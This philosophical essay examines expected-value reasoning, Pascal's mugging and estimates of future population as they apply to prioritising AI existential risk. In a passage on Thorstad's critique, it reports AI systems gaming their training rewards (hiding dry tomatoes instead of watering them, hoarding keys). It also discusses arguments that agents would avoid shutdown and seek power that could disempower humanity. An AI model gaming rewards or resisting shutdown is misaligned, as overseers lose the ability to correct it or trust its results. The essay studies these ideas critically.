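# Very large numbers, tiny probabilities and unreliable estimates in setting priorities on AI risk

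## Expected value and the argument from large numbers

The argument from large numbers is an ethical argument about how to choose among ways of doing good. It holds that, because the future could contain far more people than the present, even a tiny cut in the risk of human extinction is worth more than ordinary good works, such as protecting children from malaria. Philosophers have applied the argument to asteroids, engineered pandemics, nuclear war and the possibility that advanced AI systems cause a catastrophe from which humanity never recovers. It combines a view about which lives count, estimates of quantities that nobody can measure directly, and a rule for choosing under uncertainty.

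### Expected value

The rule is to choose the option with the highest expected value. An option's expected value is the probability-weighted sum of the values of its possible outcomes: multiply the value of each outcome by its probability, then add up the results. For outcomes with values v₁, v₂ and so on, and probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on,

EV = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + …

*Tiny probabilities of great value*, an introductory essay on decision theory, compares two charities. Charity A saves one person for certain. Charity B has a 1% chance of saving 1,000 people and otherwise saves nobody. If value is simply the number of lives saved, A has an expected value of 1 and B has an expected value of 0.01 × 1,000 = 10. Maximizing expected value therefore favors B, even though a donor to B will almost certainly achieve nothing. One common reason for trusting this rule is that a donor who made hundreds of independent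 bets like B could expect to save an average of about ten lives per bet. This reasoning is harder to apply to human extinction, which can happen only once.

Careful people also weight outcomes by probability in ordinary life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* discusses a case from the philosopher Frank Jackson, in which a doctor has three drugs for a patient with a minor skin complaint. Drug A will relieve the complaint without curing it. One of drugs B and C will cure it and the other will kill the patient, but the doctor cannot tell which is which. Suppose relief scores +90, a cure +100 and death −100. Drugs B and C then each have an expected score of zero, against 90 for drug A. The doctor should prescribe A, even though she knows it is not the best drug. If she looked only for the option most likely to turn out best, she would choose B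 or C and risk killing the patient.

Decision theorists more often speak of expected utility than of expected value. Expected value takes the worth of outcomes as given, so that saving two lives is exactly twice as good as saving one. Expected utility theory in its general form requires only that better outcomes receive higher numbers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that someone who judges outcomes by total welfare could still be averse to risk, by using numbers that rise more slowly than welfare does. The argument from large numbers, in its usual form, relies on expected value.

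### Existential risk and the size of a reduction

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future potential. The baseline risk is the probability that the catastrophe happens if the agent does nothing. The risk difference is how much one grant, career or policy changes that probability. Suppose, for illustration, that the baseline risk is 10% and a research grant lowers it to 9.999999%. The risk difference is one millionth of a percentage point, or 10^-8 (one in a hundred million).

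Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, distinguishes two meanings of "a 20% reduction in risk". A relative reduction of 20% takes a risk from 10% to 8%, while an absolute reduction of 20% takes a risk from 30% to 10%. The argument from large numbers needs the absolute reduction. If N future lives depend on avoiding the catastrophe and the baseline risk is r, the expected number of future lives is (1 − r) × N. Lowering the risk by d raises that number to (1 − r + d) × N, a gain of d × N. The baseline risk cancels out of the gain, although d cannot exceed r.

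### The argument in steps

1. Possible future lives count: a good life that will exist only if humanity survives has value, as a present life does.
2. There may be vastly many such lives.
3. An existential catastrophe would prevent them.
4. Something we can do now lowers the probability of that catastrophe by some amount.
5. We should rank our options by expected value.
6. So even a tiny reduction in existential risk is worth more than ordinary good works.

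Counting possible lives requires more than a general concern for posterity. The value of separate lives must add up, so that the billionth happy person contributes about as much as the first, and a life must not lose value merely because it lies far in the future. Bostrom (2003) states both conditions in *Astronomical Waste*, adding that weaker versions are enough if some significant part of what is good adds up in this way and any discount for time is modest. He also assumes that the future lives would be worth living, which he considers a weak assumption because most people already think this of present lives.

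The claim about numbers requires only a modest probability that the future population will be enormous, because expected value multiplies each possible population by its probability, and the product is still enormous. The claim that catastrophe would prevent these lives rests on an easily missed assumption that they would come about if this particular catastrophe did not happen. Someone who expects humanity to die out a few centuries later anyway cannot count a billion years of people as a benefit of surviving now.

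The claim that our action lowers the risk is a causal one, and the direction of the effect matters as much as its size. If a project is as likely to raise the risk as to lower it by the same amount, its risk difference is zero, and multiplying by any population still gives zero. Ranking options by expected value also means trading probability against stakes at a fixed rate. If an option's chance of success is halved and the number of lives at stake is doubled, its rank stays the same, no matter how many times this is repeated.

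Even if all of this is granted, the conclusion holds only for risk reductions above a threshold. If 10^16 lives are at stake, reducing the risk by 10^-16 is worth one life in expectation, and any smaller reduction does worse than a charity that saves one person for certain. The argument therefore doesn't establish that every reduction, however small, does more good than the alternatives, but the threshold is very low and falls further as the estimate of the future population rises.

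### Bostrom's calculations

The best-known versions of the argument are those of Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford. He began a 2003 paper by asking how much value humanity loses by being slow to develop the technology to settle other star systems. He used the number of stars in our local supercluster of galaxies and the computing power each could supply to estimate that every second of delay loses about 10^29 potential simulated lives. Counting only biological humans, his estimate was more than 10^13 potential lives per second.

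Bostrom concluded from figures like these that reducing existential risk matters far more than colonising space sooner, though the figures seem to favour speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, whereas people today could change the date of colonisation by years or decades at most. He calculated that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years, since a hundredth of a billion years is 10 million. He summed up the whole duty of utilitarians, who judge actions by the total well-being they produce, in the maxim "Minimize existential risk!"

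Ten years later, in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom compared risk reduction directly with saving lives. His cautious scenario, as Thorstad reconstructs it, has one billion people living on Earth for another billion years. That makes 10^18 years of human life, or 10^16 lives of a hundred years each. One millionth of one percentage point is 10^-6 × 10^-2 = 10^-8. Multiplying gives

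10^16 × 10^-8 = 10^8,

or one hundred million lives. Bostrom's own wording, at least a hundred times the value of a million human lives, comes to the same number. To see what this implies, take the figure of $5,000 per life saved through malaria bed nets, which Thorstad draws from the charity evaluator GiveWell. At that price a hundred million lives would cost $500 billion, and someone who followed the argument to the letter should be willing to pay as much for one millionth of a percentage point.

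Thorstad does not dispute the multiplication but calls it misleading. The 10^-8 has to be a reduction in the risk over the whole billion years, but people alive today mainly influence the risk in their own and nearby centuries.

Bostrom's paper also contains a much larger claim, and here the arithmetic does not come out. He takes 10^52 as a lower bound on the number of lives that a technologically mature civilisation could support, and supposes that this bound has only a 1% chance of being correct. He then considers a cut in existential risk of one billionth of one billionth of one percentage point, and says that it is worth "a hundred billion times as much as a billion human lives". With a billion as 10^9, the steps are:

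- lives at stake, after allowing for the 1% chance: 10^52 × 10^-2 = 10^50
- cut in risk: 10^-9 × 10^-9 × 10^-2 = 10^-20
- expected lives: 10^50 × 10^-20 = 10^30
- figure Bostrom states: 10^11 × 10^9 = 10^20

The stated figure is ten billion times too small. A reader raised the discrepancy in *help me understand this expected value calculation*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. A commenter wondered whether Bostrom had used the old British billion (10^12), but found that the sum still seemed off. The table sets out the possibilities, including one that starts from 10^54 years of life (10^52 lives of a hundred years each).

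| Meaning of "billion" | Starting number | After the 1% chance | Cut in risk | Product | Stated figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^9 | 10^52 lives | 10^50 | 10^-20 | 10^30 | 10^20 |
| 10^12 | 10^52 lives | 10^50 | 10^-26 | 10^24 | 10^26 |
| 10^12 | 10^54 life-years | 10^52 | 10^-26 | 10^26 | 10^26 |

The two sides are equal only in the last row, which counts years of life on one side and whole lives on the other. That row also fits poorly with the same paper's cautious scenario, where a billion people over a billion years make 10^18 life-years only if a billion is 10^9. The most likely explanation is a simple mistake, though the table is not enough to prove it.

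Correcting the slip makes Bostrom's case stronger, but the slip illustrates how easy it is to overlook a factor of ten billion when both the right answer and the wrong one are unimaginably large. If the cautious calculation were too high by the same factor, it would no longer support his conclusion, because dividing 10^8 lives by ten billion leaves one hundredth of a life.

### People who might never exist

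Each of these sums gives someone who may never be born the same weight as someone now dying of malaria. Whether that is right is a question in population ethics, the branch of philosophy that compares outcomes that differ in who exists or how many people exist.

On a total view, the best outcome is the one with the greatest sum of well-being. The main reason to hold this view is that a life that is good for the person living it seems to make the world better, and it is hard to see why that should change because of when the person lives or because their existence depended on our choice. On this view, extinction would be terrible mainly because of all the lives that would never start.

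On a person-affecting view, roughly, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody. People who hold such views give merely possible lives little or no weight, because never coming into existence is not a loss for anyone. Many also accept an asymmetry, on which we have a duty not to create miserable lives but no duty to create happy ones.

Both positions have difficulties. A total view implies that creating enough happy people could make up for serious harm to people who already exist. Person-affecting views have difficulty with a case from Derek Parfit, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also cites. A woman can conceive now and have a child whose life will be hard but worth living, or wait and have a different child whose life will be better. Most people think she has a reason to wait, but if she conceives now, her choice is worse for nobody.

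The choice between these views greatly changes the expected value. Bostrom estimated that, if only existing people count, sudden extinction would take an average of 40 years from each of the roughly six billion people then alive. He considered this loss broadly comparable to those from world poverty, hunger and disease, so preventing it would be very important but would not dominate everything else. On this view, reducing the risk by 10^-8 would save sixty lives in expectation, compared with a hundred million in the cautious calculation for the total view.

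Bostrom did not think this removed the large numbers entirely. A breakthrough in life extension might let some people alive now live for billions of subjective years, and he thought it overconfident to put the chance of this below about 1%. The stakes could then be astronomical even for existing people. But the practical advice would change, because speed would matter as well as safety if those people were to survive long enough to benefit.

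### Two separate worries

Many people who meet the argument feel that something is wrong with it, and they may feel this for two quite different reasons. The first is that the numbers are unreliable. A critic quoted in Slate Star Codex's *Stop Adding Zeroes* (2015) complained that such arguments create a false sense of precision by attaching probabilities to mere beliefs. Expected value is meant for people who are uncertain, so imprecision alone is not a decisive objection. The objection is stronger if the errors run in a predictable direction. This can happen when people single out the causes with the highest estimates, since an estimate can be high because of error as well as merit.

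The Pascalian worry is that acting on tiny probabilities may be a mistake even when every number is right. *Tiny probabilities of great value* adds to the charity example a Charity Z, which has a probability of 10^-26 of saving 10^27 people. Its expected value is again ten lives, so a donor who maximizes expected value must prefer it to saving one person for certain. The numbers are stipulated, so there is no estimate to correct, yet many people still find the choice deeply counterintuitive. They react the same way to Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger's wildly improbable promise has the higher expected value because its stated stakes are vast. In *Small Probabilities and High Stakes*, Tarsney (2026) asks how much anyone should give up for a tiny probability of an astronomically large gain. Those who accept fanaticism, the thesis that any probability can outweigh a sure good if the stakes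 are high enough, answer that no finite sacrifice is too great in principle.

Resolving one of these worries does not resolve the other. Suppose closer study showed that the future would hold 10^10 lives rather than 10^16. Reducing the risk by 10^-8 would then be worth 100 lives, a millionth of the earlier figure. That is still better than saving one person for certain, but it still depends on a one-in-a-hundred-million chance, so anyone who objected to letting a person die for such a chance has as much reason to object as before. Now suppose instead that somebody proved expected value to be the right guide at every probability, however small. If the grant really reduces the risk by 10^-18 rather than 10^-8, it is worth 10^16 × 10^-18, or one hundredth of a life, which is less than the one life the charity would save.

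In practice, the two worries affect each other. Thorstad, who grants a total view for the sake of argument and attacks the estimates, observes that critics who object on grounds of population ethics or decision theory have a hard task if they concede that reducing existential risk is orders of magnitude better than the alternatives. He cites an estimate by the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill that early efforts to detect dangerous asteroids cost fourteen cents per expected life saved. On that estimate, the efforts were about 36,000 times as cost-effective as bed nets at $5,000 a life. A long shot is much easier to turn down if its expected value is only twice that of the safe option.

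## Pascal's mugging and whether work on AI risk resembles it

### From the wager to the mugging

Pascal's mugging is named after Blaise Pascal, the seventeenth-century mathematician who argued that it is prudent to believe in God. Believers gain an infinite reward if God exists and lose a finite amount of time and pleasure if he does not. Any probability above zero, multiplied by infinity, is infinite, so belief has the higher expected value however unlikely God is to exist. A standard reply is that there are many possible gods, and one might reward only Muslims while another rewards only atheists. Every option then has infinite expected value, so the comparison no longer favours any of them.

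*Pascal's Mugging* (2007), by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, replaces the infinite stakes of Pascal's wager with finite ones. A stranger demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. The arrows are a notation for very large numbers. 3↑3 is 3 × 3 × 3 = 27, and 3↑↑3 is 3^27 = 7,625,597,484,987. 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents (3 to the power of 3 to the power of 3, and so on) with 7,625,597,484,987 threes in it. The stranger's number has one more arrow and is far larger.

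The finite stakes matter because opposing possibilities then cancel less easily. The stranger might instead kill all those people only if he gets the money. With infinite stakes, that possibility alone would spoil the comparison between paying and refusing. With finite stakes, the two possibilities cancel only if their probabilities are exactly equal, and people do what they say at least slightly more often than they do the opposite. Even a minute difference in probability, multiplied by 3↑↑↑↑3, outweighs everything else the victim cares about.

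Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, turned the case into a dialogue with smaller numbers. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet, which holds 10 livres, and promises to bring back ten times as much tomorrow. Pascal thinks there may be a one-in-a-thousand chance of that. The mugger raises the offer to 2,000 times the contents, but Pascal thinks a payment of 20,000 livres is much less likely. The mugger then claims magical powers to grant any finite amount of happiness, and asks how likely he is to deliver whatever he promises. Pascal says one in 10 quadrillion (10^-16). The wallet is worth one happy day to him, so at those odds a promise of 10 quadrillion happy days would be a fair exchange. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion (10^18), which is worth 10^18 × 10^-16 = 100 days in expectation. Pascal maximizes expected value and can find no flaw in the mathematics,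 so he hands over the wallet.

Pascal's mistake, if he makes one, may come before he multiplies the probability by the payoff. While he and the mugger were discussing money, Pascal lowered the probability as the promise grew. When they turned to magic, he gave a single probability for every promise the mugger might make, so the mugger could choose the size afterwards.

### Why a preference for simple hypotheses is no protection

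One common way of setting priors, the probabilities someone assigns before seeing a given piece of evidence, does not lower them nearly fast enough as the stakes rise. Solomonoff induction formalizes the idea that simpler hypotheses deserve more credence. It measures a hypothesis's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that specifies it. Each extra bit halves the prior probability, so a hypothesis that takes 20 bits to specify starts at 2^-20, or about one in a million.

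Yudkowsky's later essay *Pascal's Muggle* (2013) compares two offers. If a stranger offers to save a googol lives (10^100), a simplicity prior can offset the size of the number. A full description of his higher universe, its computers and his reasons for wanting five dollars plausibly takes more than 332 bits. Since 2^-332 is about 10^-100, the expected number of lives saved is less than one. If he instead offers to save a googolplex lives (10 to the power of a googol), the description would need roughly a googol bits to offset that. But the number itself takes only a few words to define. If the whole story takes 1,100 bits, its prior probability is about 10^-331. Multiplying a googolplex by that probability only lowers the exponent from a googol to a googol minus 331, which makes no practical difference.

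An agent with this prior runs into difficulty even without a mugger. For every hypothesis, there is a slightly more complicated one with vastly higher stakes, so when the agent adds up the expected value of an action, the terms keep growing and the sum never converges. Yudkowsky raised this as a problem for AI design, because a program that strictly followed the procedure would pay the mugger, while a person would dismiss the threat. He considered penalising hypotheses that require a lot of computing time or memory, but doubted this solution. The penalty would also favour the theory that galaxies are lights painted on a backdrop, because a backdrop takes far less computation than real galaxies.

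He also thinks that Bostrom's dialogue misses this difficulty. If a random stranger offered him 10^18 happy days, he would put the chance that the stranger had such powers below one in 10^18. In his view, the difficulty arises only with much larger numbers, such as a googolplex.

### The leverage penalty

The economist Robin Hanson suggested a different kind of penalty, based on how rarely anyone is in a position to decide the fate of many others. In a world of N people, only a handful can be solely responsible for what happens to all N. For someone picked at random from that world, the chance of being one of the handful is therefore about 1 in N, give or take a constant factor c. Yudkowsky calls this a leverage penalty. The expected number of lives that the victim saves by paying is then

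N × (c / N) = c.

N cancels out, so the mugger gains nothing by raising his offer from a googolplex to 3↑↑↑3. But if the victim sees evidence that is L times as likely when the mugger is honest as when he is lying, the expected number of lives rises to about c × L, whatever the value of N.

The leverage penalty is not enough by itself. If the probability of saving N lives for five dollars is exactly 1/N, the expected result is one life saved for five dollars, which is far cheaper than the $5,000 per life of bed nets. Yudkowsky therefore combines the leverage penalty with the older complexity penalty, which also allows the expected-value sums to converge.

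His main objection is that anyone who applied the leverage penalty mechanically would be unable to learn from overwhelming evidence. He calls such a person a Pascal's Muggle, after the word for non-magical people in the Harry Potter books. In his story, the victim puts the chance of being able to save a googolplex people at about one in a googolplex. The mugger then tears open the sky in blue fire, but the victim still refuses. By his own reasoning he is right to, because he would need around a googol bits of evidence, and it will always be more likely that his brain has malfunctioned. Later a colleague brings him simple equations that fit all the data on dark energy. He has to reject these too, because they imply that our descendants could create a googolplex people, which would put people alive today in a position to affect a googolplex lives.

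The leverage penalty is a much weaker objection when the numbers are on the scale of our own universe. Yudkowsky supposes, very loosely, that the galaxies within reach could support 10^80 centuries of life, and that the hundred billion humans so far can determine whether they do. He puts the prior probability of being one of those humans at around 10^-68. Evidence amounting to 226 bits is enough to overcome that prior, and human eyes send the brain about a million bits every second. Looking round a room can convince someone that they live on Earth, provided that few beings elsewhere, for instance in simulations of our period, have the same experiences. Almost all of the improbability of helping to save the future comes from the improbability of being an early human, so the penalty does little to discredit work on existential risk.

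For the larger numbers, Yudkowsky offers two replies and is not fully satisfied with either. The first is that the victim should pay once the sky opens. If that sight is a billion times more likely with an honest mugger than with a lying one, paying now has an expected value of about a billion lives. Paying is then sensible, but the victim's state of mind is odd, because they remain almost certain that the mugger is lying. The second is that a person who sees such evidence should conclude that the prior was badly chosen and think again, instead of multiplying an absurdly small number by a large one. Only evidence the person has actually seen can justify this, so asking the victim to imagine a hole in the sky is not enough. Yudkowsky concedes that the second reply is incoherent by strict Bayesian standards and calls the whole problem wide open.

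The penalty also does not cover Bostrom's version of the mugging, in which the mugger offers all the happy days to Pascal himself, so Pascal does not need to control anyone else's fate. Counting days of life instead of people may extend the penalty to this case, but Hanson's reason for it, that few people can control the fate of many, applies less clearly to one very long life.

### A mugging drawn from research on existential risk

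Yudkowsky and Bostrom both give their muggers magical powers. Dylan Balfour (2021), in *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, uses published research instead. A stranger in a pub asks a descendant of Pascal to buy him a pint, and hands him a pile of papers on the long-term future. From these Pascal accepts Bostrom's cautious figure of ten quadrillion (10^16) future lives. The stranger then says that a secret organisation is about to release a plague that will kill everyone. Pascal gives this a probability of one in a billion. According to the stranger, the only laboratory close to a vaccine belongs to the brewery that makes the beer, and it needs another £2 to pay its electricity bill. Pascal gives that one in a million. The pint is therefore worth

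10^-9 × 10^-6 × 10^16 = 10 lives.

Pascal objects that humanity will probably die out later from some other cause, and puts the chance at 99%. That reduces the value of the pint to a tenth of a life, still a remarkable return on £2. (The stranger converts this into 200 days. At his own figure of 20,000 days per life, it should be 2,000.)

The stranger then tells Pascal that the same reasoning applies to everything he does. Suppose he is choosing between two shops. The road to one passes an important diplomatic building, so going there slightly raises his chance of crashing into an envoy who is about to prevent a nuclear war. Pascal invents a story against the second shop, whose bright orange branding could make its customers, including some future leader, more impulsive. He hopes that such stories balance out, but the stranger answers that they would have to balance exactly. With 10^16 lives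 at stake, a difference in probability of one in a quadrillion is worth ten lives in expectation, which easily outweighs the price of the groceries.

Neither a complexity penalty nor a leverage penalty helps Pascal much here, because 10^16 is small compared with the numbers they are meant to handle. The argument is weak because he makes up the probabilities on the spot. If the true chance were 10^-20 instead of 10^-15, the pint would be worth a ten-thousandth of a life even before the 99% correction, and nobody can tell 10^-15 from 10^-20 by introspection. Pascal also never asks what else £2 might do for the survival of humanity, though if a pint has one chance in a quadrillion of averting extinction, so do many other purchases.

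Adrian Kent, a physicist at Cambridge, makes that comparison part of a general test in *Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures* (2026). He writes p for the probability of a hypothesis and I for its impact. He says that before we let a large product pI sway us, we need at least a lower bound for p, an upper bound for I, and a search for other hypotheses with products as large or larger. The lower bound is necessary because being unable to rule out a hypothesis doesn't set a minimum for p. Without an upper bound for I, a mugger can make up for any amount of doubt by raising the stakes. And a large product is a poor reason to act on one hypothesis if a hundred others have the same product.

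Kent recalls an older dispute that illustrates the first requirement. Around 2000, physicists assessed the chance that a particle collider would create "killer strangelets", hypothetical particles that might set off a reaction and destroy the Earth. Kent pointed out that an upper bound of 2 × 10^-5 on this chance still allowed for an expected loss of about 10^5 lives, or very roughly 10^13 if future people count. The bound was too weak to show that the experiment was safe, but an upper bound also gives no reason to think that the danger is real.

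Kent applies his test to a proposal of his own. He suspects there is physics beyond quantum theory, that it might permit much more powerful computers, and that humans should look for it before AI systems take over the research. He gives a 1% chance that new kinds of measurement would lead to much more powerful computing in the medium term. He thinks even a credence a thousand times smaller would justify the research, unless the mugging problem requires us to scale down the impact very heavily. He admits he has no definitive answers to his own questions. His table of credences describes the impacts in words, such as "Technological and AI revolution", so it omits the upper bound he asks for.

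### The reply that an AI catastrophe is not improbable

Many people who work on AI risk reject the comparison with the mugging because they do not think the probability is tiny. Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, defends the principle that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it. Huw Price, a philosopher who formerly directed research on existential risk at Cambridge, accepts that someone could push this principle to absurdity by telling a big enough story. He thinks this is irrelevant to AI, where the probabilities people claim are "very far from tiny". He suggests the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, about one in ten million flights, as a crude upper limit on the risk we should accept from a technology that threatens the species.

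The probabilities people give for AI risk are far above that limit. When asked how likely humanity is to go extinct within ten years, people who work on AI safety commonly answer 10%, 20% or 50%, and a few say 99%. These answers are weak evidence about the true risk, because people who think the danger is small mostly choose other jobs. But even if a sceptic said 1%, that would be a chance of a familiar size, a little lower than the chance that two people in a group of four share a birthday.

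All such figures depend on arguments, and Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, attacks one of the most important. Instrumental convergence is the idea that agents with very different goals would find the same means useful, above all power, and would therefore pursue them. Thorstad separates three claims:

- Power would help with a wide range of goals.
- A wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to seek it.
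- They would seek it to a degree that, if they succeeded, would permanently disempower humanity.

The argument for catastrophe depends on the last of these, which is much harder to support than the first. Thorstad observes that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but that he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

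Thorstad accepts that AI systems can acquire faulty goals in training. One system, rewarded for reducing the number of visibly dry tomatoes, learned to put a bucket over its head and stop watering them. Another, which had learned to open chests with keys, began collecting keys and ignoring the chests. Thorstad regards these as small errors, often in very simple systems, and far from a willingness to sacrifice humanity.

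Thorstad also examines a theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues, who model an agent that moves between states with different rewards. In the cases the theorem covers, at least as many of the possible ways to shuffle those rewards among the states favour keeping options open as favour closing them off. Since shutdown closes off all options, Turner and colleagues infer that agents will tend to avoid it. Thorstad replies that the same reasoning implies that agents would enter any sufficiently large network of harmless states, such as one in which they did nothing but count sheep. He also argues that we can infer little from the number of possible shuffles about an agent whose values come from training. He would rather help an old woman across the street than rob her, and he could not easily have had the opposite preferences just because someone can write them down.

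Some of Thorstad's evidence is weak. He asked GPT-4o, which he describes as far from the best model, whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up cancer research, and it refused for good moral reasons. A written answer to a hypothetical question is a poor guide to what a system will do when it has tools and a task to finish. He also gives no probability of his own. He argues that leading arguments for catastrophic power-seeking fail to establish it, which is a reason to lower an estimate of the risk but hardly to put it near zero. Suppose someone estimated the risk at 10% because of the power-seeking argument, then decided the argument had only a one in ten chance of working. Their estimate would fall to about 1%, or a little more if they saw other routes to catastrophe.

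### What one person's action changes

Even so, a high baseline risk does not show that working on AI safety is unlike paying the mugger. A thought experiment from online debates about AI safety illustrates this. At the end of time, God will toss a coin that sends everyone to heaven if it lands heads and to hell if it lands tails. A stranger offers to make the coin land heads in exchange for your wallet. You think there is one chance in 10^15 that he is telling the truth, and he reminds you that the fate of 10^16 people depends on the coin. When you say that this sounds like a Pascal's mugging, he replies that it cannot be one, because the chance of hell is 50%. But that is the baseline risk, and the chance that paying him changes the outcome is still less than one in 10^15.

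The reply fails because, in expectation, half of that 10^16 will be in danger of hell whether or not he has your wallet. Paying would lower the chance of hell by 0.5 × 10^-15, which is tiny however high the baseline risk is. Price's reply therefore gives governments and scientific institutions a good reason to take AI risk seriously, as he intended, but it leaves open how much a particular donor or researcher can do. It can even be unclear whether they would raise or lower the risk, since people in AI safety disagree about which projects raise it.

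Some critics instead assign the tiny probability to the assumption that the future will contain an astronomical number of people. A high baseline risk lowers that probability further, since a species with a large chance of dying out this century is less likely to last a billion years.

Defenders of AI safety work often answer that tiny differences in risk are common in ordinary life. The Effective Altruism Forum's topic entry *Pascal's mugging* compares the case for such causes to the case for voting. Suppose a voter has one chance in ten million of deciding an election, and the better government would be worth $100 to each of 100 million people. The vote is then worth $1,000 in expectation, and few people would call voting for that reason a case of Pascal's mugging.

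Voters, however, can estimate the chance of a tie from polls and past results, and they know which candidate their vote helps. Votes also add up, so a candidate may well lose if a hundred thousand supporters stay at home, whereas if a hundred thousand people each bought a pint with an independent one-in-a-quadrillion chance of saving the world, the chance that any of them succeeded would be only about one in ten billion. Many people also vote for reasons unrelated to deciding the result, such as keeping democracy going, so their willingness to vote does not prove that they accept gambles on tiny probabilities.

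AI safety work, like voting, is a collective effort. If ten thousand people together lowered the risk by one percentage point, their average contribution would be one in a million. But the effect of one more researcher is harder to estimate than the effect of one more vote, because there is no record of past AI catastrophes to estimate it from. It is also less certain whether that researcher would lower the risk or raise it.

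### Which work the label fits

The label "Pascal's mugging" does not fit a law, a testing regime or a large research programme that could plausibly reduce a risk from 10% to 9%. People buy insurance and redesign aircraft for much smaller reductions. Anyone who opposes such a measure has to argue that it would not work, that it costs too much or that the baseline estimate is wrong.

The comparison with Pascal's mugging does fit an appeal that depends entirely on the size of the future. One example is Bostrom's argument for cutting existential risk by one billionth of one billionth of one percentage point. Another is a fundraiser who is told that his project is very unlikely to work and answers by citing how many people might one day live in other galaxies. He could say the same about any project. The comparison also fits everyday acts that could conceivably affect AI policy, even for someone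 who puts the baseline risk at 50%.

A single career or grant is harder to classify, because it depends on what supports the estimated risk difference. An estimate of one in a million is much closer to a vote than to a mugging if there is evidence that similar work has changed how developers build or test their systems. Without such evidence, the estimate does not meet Kent's demand for a lower bound. Yudkowsky complains that people now use "Pascal's mugging" for any charitable appeal with high stakes, whether or not the probability is low. He expects people who live before the decisive developments in AI to find plenty of medium-sized chances to affect the future. That expectation is about risk differences, so a high baseline risk is not enough to support it.

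## How many future lives are at stake

Published estimates of the number of future lives range from about 20 billion to 10^52. Most of that gap comes from different assumptions about how long humanity will last, how far it will spread and whether minds running on computers would count. Differences in measurements explain very little of it.

### From one planet to 10^52 lives

Suppose that ten billion people live on Earth at any one time and that each lives for a hundred years. That makes 10^10 lives a century. A billion years is 10^7 centuries, so if the population holds steady for that long, the total is

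10^10 × 10^7 = 10^17 lives,

or about a million times the number of humans who have lived so far. Bostrom's cautious figure of 10^16 comes from the same sum with one billion people. Both figures assume that Earth stays habitable for a billion years. Tarsney, in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (2023), works with 500 million years, roughly the earliest point at which the brightening Sun might make the planet uninhabitable, but that only halves the total. It matters far more whether something else ends human history first.

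Larger totals require people to leave Earth. Greaves and MacAskill, whose estimates Thorstad sets out, suppose that the solar system could support 10^19 lives a century for 10^8 centuries, or 10^27 lives in total. That would mean a billion times as many people alive at once as on Earth, so most of them would presumably have to live in artificial habitats. For the Milky Way, they suppose 10^25 lives a century for 10^11 centuries, or 10^36 in total. The Milky Way figure assumes that travel between stars is feasible, that people will want to do it, and that they will fill the places they reach.

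The number of future lives depends greatly on how densely people settle space. In what Tarsney calls the "Space Opera" scenario, people live on Earth-like planets at familiar densities. He assumes an average of 300 million people per star, because most stars are red dwarfs and many have no suitable planet. With 200 billion stars, the Milky Way would then hold 6 × 10^19 people at a time. Greaves and MacAskill suppose a population more than a hundred thousand times larger.

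Bostrom's largest totals come from simulated minds. Suppose our descendants surround a star with computers that use as much of its light as possible, and run simulations of happy human minds on them. By Bostrom's estimate, an average star could support 10^25 such lives at a time. Tarsney counts about 2 × 10^14 stars in our local supercluster and expects the last stars to burn out in about 10^14 years, or 10^12 centuries. If every star supported that many minds until then, the total would be

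10^25 × (2 × 10^14) × 10^12 = 2 × 10^51 lives.

The calculation errs on the high side, since many stars will burn out much sooner than it assumes, but it shows how a total can reach about 10^52. Defenders of the argument still cite this figure, as in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*.

Those lives count only if a computer running a simulated mind has experiences, and if those experiences matter as ours do. Someone who thinks there is a 1% chance that simulated minds matter could multiply 10^25 by 0.01 and still have an expected 10^23 lives per star, so even strong doubt leaves a very large total. Tarsney is unsure whether to treat the doubt this way. Whether a simulated mind feels anything looks like a question of fact, but the doubt may also seem closer to moral uncertainty, and philosophers disagree about whether to handle moral uncertainty by averaging.

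### When the risk recurs every century

All these totals describe how many people could live if nothing went wrong. To get an expected number, we have to multiply each century's lives by the chance that humanity reaches the end of that century. In *High risk, low reward* (2023), Thorstad does this with a simple model from the philosopher Toby Ord. Suppose the risk of extinction is r in every century. The chance of surviving one century is 1 − r, the chance of surviving two is (1 − r)², and so on. The expected number of further centuries is the sum of these chances:

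(1 − r) + (1 − r)² + (1 − r)³ + … = (1 − r)/r.

Ord puts the risk of existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six. If r stayed at 1/6, humanity could expect (5/6)/(1/6) = 5 more centuries. If r were 1%, it could expect 0.99/0.01 = 99. The table applies the formula to the totals above, assuming for simplicity that the same number of people live in every century.

| Scenario | Lives per century | Total if nothing goes wrong | Expected total, r = 1/6 | Expected total, r = 1% |
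|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earth, one billion people | 10^9 | 10^16 | 5 × 10^9 | 10^11 |
| Earth, ten billion people | 10^10 | 10^17 | 5 × 10^10 | 10^12 |
| Solar system | 10^19 | 10^27 | 5 × 10^19 | 10^21 |
| Milky Way | 10^25 | 10^36 | 5 × 10^25 | 10^27 |

With a risk of one in six per century, humanity's chance of lasting a billion years is about 10^-792,000. To have even a one in 100 million chance of lasting that long, it would need a risk below about two in a million per century. No single generation can arrange that, and Thorstad describes it as a problem of coordination between generations. If the target is one in a million per century and one generation runs a risk of one in ten, a hundred thousand later generations would have to cut their own risk to zero to make up for it.

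The model also changes the value of making this century safer. Removing all of this century's risk would raise the expected number of centuries from (1 − r)/r to 1/r, a gain of exactly one century whatever r is, because the next generation would face the same risk as before. Halving the risk is therefore worth half a century, whether it falls from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%. An absolute reduction of d is worth d/r centuries, so the same absolute reduction is worth less when r is higher.

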